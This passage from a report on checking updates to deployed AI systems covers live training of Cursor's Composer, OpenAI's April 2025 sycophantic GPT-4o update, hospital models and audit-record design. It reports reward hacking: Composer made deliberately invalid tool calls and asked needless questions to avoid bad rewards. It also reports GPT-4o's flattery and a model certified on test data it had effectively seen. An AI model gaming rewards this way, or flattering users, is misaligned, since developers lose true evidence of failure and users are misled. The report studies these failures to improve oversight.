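4. The candidate runs through Cursor's tests, including a benchmark called CursorBench. If the results show no significant regressions, it goes live.

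The whole cycle takes about five hours. It is kept short because training works best when the data come from the same version that is learning from them. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps users. A regulator that required a month's review between versions would therefore make the training less effective, as well as delaying its benefits.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. If 10% of interactions originally led to a dissatisfied message, a relative cut of 3.13% would lower that to about 9.7%. Cursor would need roughly 140,000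 interactions in each group to detect that change reliably. A company that collects billions of tokens per cycle could plausibly reach that number, but a hospital with 460 deteriorations a year would fall far short.

The regression check is an update gate. Jackson and colleagues say it is meant to catch a version that is worse than the previous one. Unless Cursor also compares candidates with a fixed earlier version, the check is vulnerable to bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over many updates. A loss of 0.01 percentage points per update is too small for any practical test to detect, but 1,700 such losses in a year would add up to 17 percentage points.

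### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward in a way the developer did not intend. For example, a coding model might split its code into needlessly small functions because short functions score better on a measure of complexity. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose in Composer's live training.

Composer often has to call a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

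In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The problem was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

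In both cases, Composer's behaviour removed the evidence of failure from the training data. The cancer model in the earlier example had a similar effect, because few of the patients it failed to flag had a biopsy. Missing evidence can also inflate a quality score. Suppose Composer receives 80 routine requests, where 90% of its edits survive, and 20 risky ones, where 40% survive. If it makes one edit for each request, 80% of its edits survive overall. If it instead responds to every risky request with a question, its survival rate rises to 90%, although it is doing less work. A provider that reports how many edits survive should therefore also report how many requests led to an edit.

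### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. The model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they say that because real users are trying to get something done, each attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report, whereas in a simulation the model would simply score higher.

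The argument is persuasive for failures that interrupt someone's work. A programmer whose request ends in a broken tool call knows at once that something has gone wrong. But the two cases are weak evidence for the argument, because Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the unnecessary questions and do not say how Cursor discovered the broken calls.

The argument also depends on its stated condition that the reward captures what users want. Users can only react to what they notice, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit works but contains a security flaw, it may stay in the code for months and count as a success throughout. In the laboratory programming experiment, even people whose task was to find mistakes accepted more wrong programs after the model's training. Real users are therefore likely to expose obvious failures quickly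 and hidden ones late, if at all.

Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Some hidden faults would have time to appear, though often after Cursor had replaced the version that caused them.

### An update that users liked

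In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and real users rewarded the sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because of the risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

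OpenAI updated GPT-4o through scheduled retraining, not continuous learning. It released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one update. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

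The new reward made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The FDA's advice that manufacturers assess planned changes in combination as well as individually addresses this risk.

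OpenAI had several checks in place before release.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testing | Staff judged the model's behaviour by talking to it | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
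| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process | No result |

The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results from the automated evaluations and the A/B test. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

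### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. When a model is trained to earn approval, its ratings can rise whether or not its answers improve. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness to the extent that Cursor trains its model on the same user reactions it reports as results. A better test would include at least one measure not used in training, such as expert ratings of whether the model was right to agree with the user.

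OpenAI could probably have built such a test. It was already researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. The failure was therefore partly organisational. Better statistics would not have prevented it, because a larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger.

Testers' doubts should not necessarily block an update. A few people's impressions may be wrong, and a company that acted on every one of them would reject many good versions. To know how much weight to give its testers, OpenAI would need to count how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well, and one widely publicised failure cannot provide that count. Companies rarely write long explanations of updates that went smoothly, so published cases are a poor guide to how often a warning sign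 correctly predicts a problem.

### The rollback and the new release process

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

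The episode lasted about five days. Feedback from users helped expose the fault, as Jackson and colleagues would predict, but only after the update had reached a very large number of people. People in the A/B test had seen the same behaviour and seemed to like it. A flattering answer may please the person who receives it and look wrong mainly to someone who sees many such answers. That would explain why the problem became clear only after wide release.

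OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the earlier version. A provider on Cursor's schedule could release about 24 versions in five days. If it noticed a similar fault at the end of that period, it would first have to work out which version had introduced the fault and whether later versions had learned from conversations the fault had affected.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measures or expert judgement and A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes had given too little detail. It promised to announce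 even subtle changes in future and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so its account cannot show whether it kept them or whether they worked. The company explained its reasoning with unusual frankness but published almost no measurements. It did not give the size of the A/B test or say how often each version gave sycophantic answers. Outsiders could have compared ChatGPT's answers to the same questions before and after the update, but only if they had started before anyone knew there was a problem. Once the rollback was complete, they could no longer test the faulty version in ChatGPT.

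### Following quality over time

To find out how often updates go wrong, researchers need to follow systems on a fixed schedule, including those that cause no scandal. For hospital models, the long records discussed earlier come mostly from replaying old data, in which no doctor had acted on the model's predictions. Frequent retraining looked beneficial in one such replay but harmful in simulations where doctors acted on the predictions, so its benefit depends on how doctors respond, which replayed records do not capture.

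Live studies include the effect of treatment but rarely follow one model through a series of updates. The trial of eCARTv5, for example, used the same version in three health systems, and its results varied between places. A hospital that compared its own results with figures from elsewhere could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of an update.

Dolin and colleagues describe the usual evaluation of deployed clinical models as manual and sporadic, with clinicians looking mainly at average performance. By the time they detect a decline, it may already have caused significant harm. Irregular checks also make the cause of a decline harder to find. If a hospital tested the ward model in January and again in July and found that sensitivity had fallen by five points, the cause could be any of six updates, a change in the patients or a change in how staff responded to alerts.

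Outsiders can audit commercial language models without the provider's permission, so the provider cannot control which results are published. The citation audit described earlier compared separately named releases, so the auditors at least knew which model they were testing. If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, an auditor who repeats a test can detect a difference but cannot tell whether it comes from new parameters, new instructions or new search software. The parameters may not be the cause, because in the citation audit a higher limit on searches was enough to make one model's citations far less reliable.

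### Counts of authorised devices

Registers cover a whole market, including products that nobody has chosen as a case study. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of tools had a surveillance plan. This suggests that planned monitoring is uncommon, but it does not show how much monitoring takes place, because manufacturers may neglect their plans and hospitals may monitor devices whose manufacturers have no plan.

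Similarly, counting authorised change plans would not show how often manufacturers update their devices. A manufacturer with a plan may never update its device, or may release 12 versions in a year without adding an entry to the FDA's list.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence of benefit for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Lunde linked the FDA's list and a radiology catalogue to a trial register and a database of medical papers.

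| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the studies Lunde found, 62% were observational, and their patient groups were small and similar. Lunde attributes this to financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals, and the rule that lets a device reach the market by resembling an existing one.

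These counts matter for updates because a gate usually compares a candidate with the version the FDA authorised. If nobody has shown that the authorised version helps patients, a candidate that matches its accuracy may not help them. For example, the ward model could keep its sensitivity at 90% for years without anyone knowing whether its alerts save lives.

The counts probably understate how much testing has taken place. Lunde's search would miss a hospital's unpublished evaluation and could miss a trial registered elsewhere. Some devices, such as software that shortens a scan, can also be worthwhile without directly affecting survival. The 0.2% therefore measures public evidence on the outcomes that matter most to patients, not how many devices work.

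Recall figures are even less informative about AI. The United States recorded more than 1,100 medical device recalls in 2025, 145 of them in the most serious class, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Those totals cover devices of every kind, and a model whose performance declines gradually may never prompt a recall.

### What surveys add

Surveys can show whether the people around a system are able to notice its mistakes. ECRI, a US healthcare safety nonprofit, asked 124 people about AI errors in the past year. Most of them were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had come across an output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

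The 35% figure is the most useful of these for judging Cursor's argument about real users. If more than a third of the respondents, most of them with safety-related jobs, cannot say whether they have seen a wrong output, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a model is working. But the survey cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because it counts a person who saw one mistake the same as a person who saw a hundred and does not record how many outputs were correct. Even if the 124 respondents were a random sample, the 31% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points.

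Between December 2025 and February 2026, the MHRA held a public consultation on how the UK should regulate AI in healthcare and received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. That figure covers only safety and performance, because the consultation asked separately about data, transparency, clinical evidence and monitoring after release.

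MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who found the rules on safety and performance insufficient ranged from 58% in the least critical group to 81% among patients and the public. Individuals sent 68% of the responses, and every question was optional. The overall figure of 73% therefore depends on who chose to reply, and it would probably have been lower if more companies and fewer patients had answered.

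In every group, between 61% and 68% of respondents said that the rules on monitoring after release were insufficient. The groups disagreed about the effect of regulation on innovation, where 77% of patients and members of the public thought the rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents found them restrictive. Their agreement on monitoring is harder to dismiss because companies would bear much of the cost of stricter monitoring and so had little reason to exaggerate. But the groups may have meant different things by "insufficient", since companies may want clearer instructions while patients may want tougher checks.

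In written answers, respondents described some of the obstacles to monitoring. Healthcare professionals said that colleagues under-report safety incidents in general, partly because of their workload. Some did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting suspected safety problems, already covers medical devices that use AI. Respondents also asked for clearer guidance on version control, and some worried that monitoring would give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential patient data. This privacy concern is greater for a system that learns from field data, because a manufacturer could use the same records to check the current version and to train the next one.

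The MHRA presents these results as respondents' views and draws no conclusion from them about how well the regulatory system performs. This is the right reading because only 16% of the organisations that answered a question about their products had an AI product on the market, so most could not report direct experience of running one.

### Monitoring across many hospitals

A new US project may provide the direct measurements that cases and surveys lack. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI medical devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had discussed the contract at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that he was looking for hospitals to help build the system but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. ECRI has also expanded its network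 for reporting device problems to include problems with AI, and has begun to receive reports.

The plan has since become more specific. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), participating hospitals will form an advisory group, and ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data on devices in use and publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. 康 adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory. The FDA's list now includes more than 1,600 authorised AI devices, so the project can examine only a fraction of them closely.

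One of the ward model's main problems is that a single hospital has too few deteriorations in a month to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Pooling data would solve this. Twenty similar hospitals would have about 770 deteriorations a month, and chance would typically move the combined sensitivity by only about one percentage point instead of five. A five-point fall would then be obvious within a month, soon enough to connect it to a particular update.

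Pooling results across the 20 hospitals works only if they all run the same version and record which one it is. If the provider retrains the model separately on each hospital's records, the pooled figure is an average of 20 different models. That average could still show whether the retraining procedure works overall, but a serious decline at one hospital would barely affect it. Cursor faces the same trade-off with its plans to adapt Composer to particular organisations, because each adapted version would have fewer users to reveal its faults.

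The hospitals will also be volunteers. Those with enough staff to share a year's data are likely to be better than average at spotting and correcting errors, so devices may look safer on the dashboards than they are elsewhere. ECRI can partly offset this with its laboratory tests because it can choose the cases itself, but a laboratory cannot reproduce how busy staff respond to alerts.

Yesil reports that recruitment will continue until March 2027. If the last hospitals to join each contribute a full year of data, the data will not be complete before March 2028. By then, a model retrained every month from December 2026 would have gone through about 15 more versions. The dashboards could still help if ECRI updated them as data arrived and separated the results by version.

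Someone must also have the authority and the means to act on what the dashboards show. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a device. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a single output, suspending the device across a unit and deciding when it is safe to use again. It also recommends drills to check that the arrangements work. OpenAI could itself restore an earlier version for all its users. A hospital that found a fault in the latest ward model could turn off the alerts, but it could return to last month's version only if the provider had kept that version and could reinstall it.

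## Records that let an outsider check the provider's tests

To judge whether a provider should have released this month's ward model, an outsider needs to know what the provider tested, on which patients, and how many other candidate models it tried.

### What the record must contain

A name such as "version 7" does not reliably identify a version, because a provider can change the file and keep the name. A hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, is safer. Changing even one parameter gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches a modern hash. A hospital can compute the hash of its installed model and compare it with the one in the test record.

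The hash has to cover everything that affects the outputs, including the alert threshold and the surrounding software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a system that hashes the training data, code, settings and parameters separately and then combines those hashes into one, so a change to any part changes the combined hash.

The record should also include the test plan, which sets the measures, the pass marks, the rule for choosing patients and the acceptable chance of error. A provider that writes its plan after seeing the results can choose whichever measure looks best. The sample description should list which patients were eligible, which ones the tester left out and why, and who decided each outcome.

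The record should include the test's error rate with each verdict, because "passed" could describe a test that half of all bad candidates pass. It should also include the number of attempts and list refused and withdrawn candidates, because a provider that reports only its successes can hide how many bad candidates it tried before one passed by luck. Finally, it should identify who holds the earlier versions and the software they need, and when somebody last tried to reinstall one.

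### Proving that the plan came first

A provider that doesn't want competitors to read its test plan in advance can publish a hash of the plan, as Usama and Qadir propose for the declared scope of an update. The provider adds a long random number to the plan, hashes the result and records the hash in a register whose dates the provider cannot alter. After the test, it releases the plan and the number so that anyone can recompute the hash. A match shows that the plan has not changed since the date in the register. Without the random number, a competitor could discover the plan by hashing likely versions, with pass marks of 85%, 86% and so on, until one matched.

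A provider could still cheat by registering ten plans with different pass marks and releasing only the one its candidate met. The register should number the plans, and the provider should have to release them all. A provider could also run the test privately, write a plan to fit the result and then register it. The hash would match, because the register records only when the plan was registered, not when the test was run. The best protection is to test on patients admitted after the registration date, since nobody can have run the test on them beforehand.

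### A record for the seventh monthly update

One hospital's 38 patient deteriorations a month are too few for a reliable test result. This imaginary record therefore assumes that 20 similar hospitals use the same version of the ward model and that an independent laboratory ran the test.

| Entry | Update 7 |
|---|---|
| Version | Candidate 7, frozen on 30 June; hash of model, alert threshold and surrounding software: 9f3a…c21e |
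| Version in use | Update 6, with its own hash |
| Test plan | Hash registered on 30 June; plan released on 3 August |
| Pass marks | Sensitivity above 86%; false alarms on fewer than 18% of stable stays |
| Sample | All ward stays that began and ended in July at the 20 hospitals, except 212 with missing observations; 16,667 remain |
| Outcomes | Death on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, from hospital records; counted by stay |
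| Sensitivity | 700 of 767 deteriorations caught (91.3%); lower bound 87% |
| False alarms | 2,544 of 15,900 stable stays (16.0%); upper bound 17% |
| Same stays, other versions | Original caught 690; update 6 caught 697 |
| Chance of passing a bad candidate | 0.06% for this update; 5% for the whole series |
| Verdict | Pass; released on 4 August |
| Earlier refusals | Update 3 (sensitivity bound 84%); update 5 (false-alarm bound 19%) |
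| Means of return | Laboratory holds every released version; one hospital went from update 6 back to update 4 in 40 minutes in a July drill |
| Not tested | Written reasons, which clinicians last checked for update 6 |

The 0.06% is the seventh update's share of a shrinking error budget, like the one in continual validation. A single test with a 5% error rate would have raised the lower bound to about 89% from the same results.

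If the provider had installed a different version, any of the hospitals could detect it by comparing hashes. If it had lowered the sensitivity mark from 88% to 86% after seeing the result, the released plan would not match the registered hash. The list of refusals would contradict any claim that every update passed. A second laboratory with access to the stored stays and candidate 7 could rerun the test and detect a false count.

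Biased sampling and wrong labels could escape all these checks, because every rerun would repeat the same mistake. Suppose the hospitals' software failed to export the records of 40 patients who went to intensive care at night, and candidate 7 missed 30 of them. Its real sensitivity would be 710 out of 807, or 88%, with a lower bound of 84%, so it should have failed. Or suppose 200 of the 767 recorded deteriorations were planned transfers after surgery, all easy to predict. The model then caught 500 of 567 real deteriorations, and the lower bound falls to 83%.

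A hash of the data shows only that the data have not changed since someone computed the hash, so it does not help here. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a way to certify models but explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges the data or chooses them freely. An outsider has to check which patients were included and what happened to them. Comparing the sample with the hospitals' admission registers would reveal the missing 40. If clinicians reviewed 50 randomly chosen deteriorations, they would find that about 13 were planned transfers. Neither check would correct for patients whom staff rescued after an alert, so the record should also show that staff were acting on update 6's alerts during the test.

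### Keeping test data out of training

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a test can be badly misleading when the provider knows the test data before finalising its model. One model earned a valid cryptographic certificate of over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy on fresh data from the same source was below 30%. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the problem. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data, or reuses test data that the provider already largely knows.

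A system that learns from field data can run into a milder form of this problem by accident, because the records that would make a good test also go into the next round of training. The hospitals therefore need to hold back July's stays until the laboratory has given its verdict, which makes the provider's training data a few weeks less current. The provider can then train later candidates on those stays. The July test would still be repeatable, because the provider froze candidate 7 before those patients arrived, but the laboratory could not use the same stays to test any candidate trained on them.

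Having the provider hold the test data would cost the least, but an outsider could not tell whether it had trained on the data or privately tried candidate models on them. A hospital already has the records, so patients' data need not move. However, it has few cases and may have no analysts. It also supplies the training data, so its own systems must keep the test data separate from the training data. A regulator has the authority to demand data from everyone, but would need a new supply every month. An independent laboratory can pool cases from many hospitals and check the labels. It seems the best choice, as long as the provider does not choose the laboratory or decide whether it gets paid.

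### Continuous auditing

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has worked on automating such checks for several years. Its page *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* notes that traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months. At that rate, the ward model would go through up to a dozen versions between audits.

*Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes the original design, which divides the work among three parties. The provider's software collects evidence during training and use and sends it through a standard interface to an auditor. The auditor compares the evidence with agreed limits and reports to a certification body, which issues or revokes the certificate. To make tampering harder, the auditor first inspects the provider's measuring software, then hashes and seals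 it. If the software changes, the auditor has to inspect it again.

The trial on real services concerned cloud security. Two services for exchanging sensitive data between banks and regulators supplied evidence automatically, and the certifying body issued a certificate. For machine learning, Knoblauch and Großmann report only initial experiments with two common tools for managing training. A later proof of concept, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025), applied part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices to a system that answers questions about medical images. This test is closer to the ward model, but it was a demonstration, not a record of audits across many updates in a hospital.

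The method is now a published specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Fraunhofer says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in writing the specification. Under the specification, the provider must define its measures and justify its pass marks before the assessment. It must also identify sources of measurement uncertainty, repeat the assessment whenever it deploys a new model, and keep results with their version and date.

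The provider still chooses the scope, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence, although an outside auditor can reject the scope. In self-assessment, the provider is also the auditor. In one of ETSI's sample reports, about an invented company, a system passes because 0.3% of its outputs and logs leaked personal data, against a limit of 0.5%. The report gives no sample size or margin of error. If the sample had been 1,000 items with three leaks, the true rate could plausibly be 0.8%, above the limit.

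### Third-party assurance and living safety arguments

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for outside assessors. It sets out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, what to ask them, and how to grade both the process and its results on four levels. The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access, so an assessor who cannot get the records has to report it.

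They tried it on two real systems. One, which tagged business documents at a large company, had already been shut down, and they interviewed four of its staff. The other, which helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people. The interviews uncovered problems: the company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen using AI, and a user of the housing system had no way to learn how it affected people. But the team did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so the trial tested whether outsiders can find faults in a process by asking about it, but not whether they can verify a score.

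Another approach is to keep a safety case up to date. This is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which each claim depends on stated evidence. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitoring systems usually report only whether a system has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim a level of confidence that rises while the system stays within its limits and drops promptly after a violation. They demonstrated the method in simulation, with a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

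On a hospital ward, a period without recorded violations may mean only that nobody noticed or reported them, so confidence could rise for the wrong reason. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also warns of too much live evidence, difficulty revising the safety argument automatically, and a lack of common standards. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want the specifications behind such arguments to change along with the model and the evidence from its use, but their paper is a research agenda, not a trial.

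Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and record-keeping for deployed AI, and found many designs and prototypes but few tests of long-term use in production.

### Cryptographic proof of a score

A provider may refuse to let a laboratory run its model. A zero-knowledge proof allows the provider to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. To prove a test score, the two sides take four steps:

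1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them.
2. The auditor chooses the test inputs.
3. The provider runs the model on them and computes a proof that the committed model earned the stated score.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof.

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one is slow, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists current proving times. One system proves a model's score on inputs the auditor has chosen. On one graphics processor, a proof for a 512-token input takes 41 to 59 seconds with a model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. Proving a training step takes longer, at two to four minutes for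 models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, which is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

If each of July's 16,667 stays required one 512-token input, proving the larger model's score would take one processor about 25 days, or 25 processors about a day, which is feasible for a monthly update. A provider that released a version every five hours could cover only about 137 inputs per processor between releases.

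Proofs for large models seem to be getting more practical. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judged in April that proofs were still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four vendors offered them and rated the method as needing more research and development. In November, Xia and colleagues listed a system from the company Attestable that proves the outputs of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second. At that speed, the July test would take about 45 hours on one processor. The systems use different security settings, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

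Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. A protected part of the chip runs the test and signs a statement of which software ran, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Giving the laboratory a copy of the ward model under a confidentiality agreement would be simpler still.

None of these methods shows that the score measures what it is meant to measure. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that techniques for checking a computation are poorly suited to assessing a model's accuracy, which depends on ground truth that may be expensive to obtain. A proof that the system caught 700 of 767 cases would still be valid if 200 of those cases were planned transfers that should not have been counted.

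### Secrets, privacy, cost and paperwork

Most of the record consists of hashes, counts and dates, which reveal little about how the model works, although providers may still object that it would give away trade secrets. The parameters can stay with the laboratory, and different readers can see different amounts. Under ETSI's provisions, for example, the developer has full documentation, the assessor sees test methods and results, and the public sees a summary. The refusals are not a trade secret, though publishing them could embarrass a provider, and nobody can interpret the passes without them.

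Patient privacy is a more serious problem. The hospitals could keep their records and run a sealed copy of the candidate themselves, sending the laboratory only the totals. The laboratory would then need to visit to check the labels. Publishing a hash of each patient's record would be unsafe, because anyone who guessed the contents could confirm the guess. The hospitals should instead hash the whole set with a secret random number. If a hospital later has to delete a patient's record, nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly, whatever the record format. A reasonable compromise is to fix a storage period in advance and have the laboratory do any repeat test within it.

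Small providers would find all this expensive. The experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed mentioned the time and money required, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Sharing test data would lower the cost. Because the outcome labels describe patients rather than models, a laboratory could use the same July hospital stays to test every provider's deterioration model, as long as no provider saw them first. A small provider could also update quarterly instead of monthly and pay for a third as many tests. Voluntary schemes will probably attract few providers, so regulators or hospital buyers would have to require the record.

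The last objection is that a provider can follow every procedure and still have a poor model. Kim and colleagues raise a similar concern, that organisations may use assurance for show. This can happen because an auditor can confirm that a plan exists, the hashes match and the dates are in order without learning anything about a patient. The record should therefore always include results on real outcomes, and the outside review of 50 cases should be compulsory. The laboratory should pick those cases only after the hospitals have submitted their data, so that nobody knows in advance which labels it will check.
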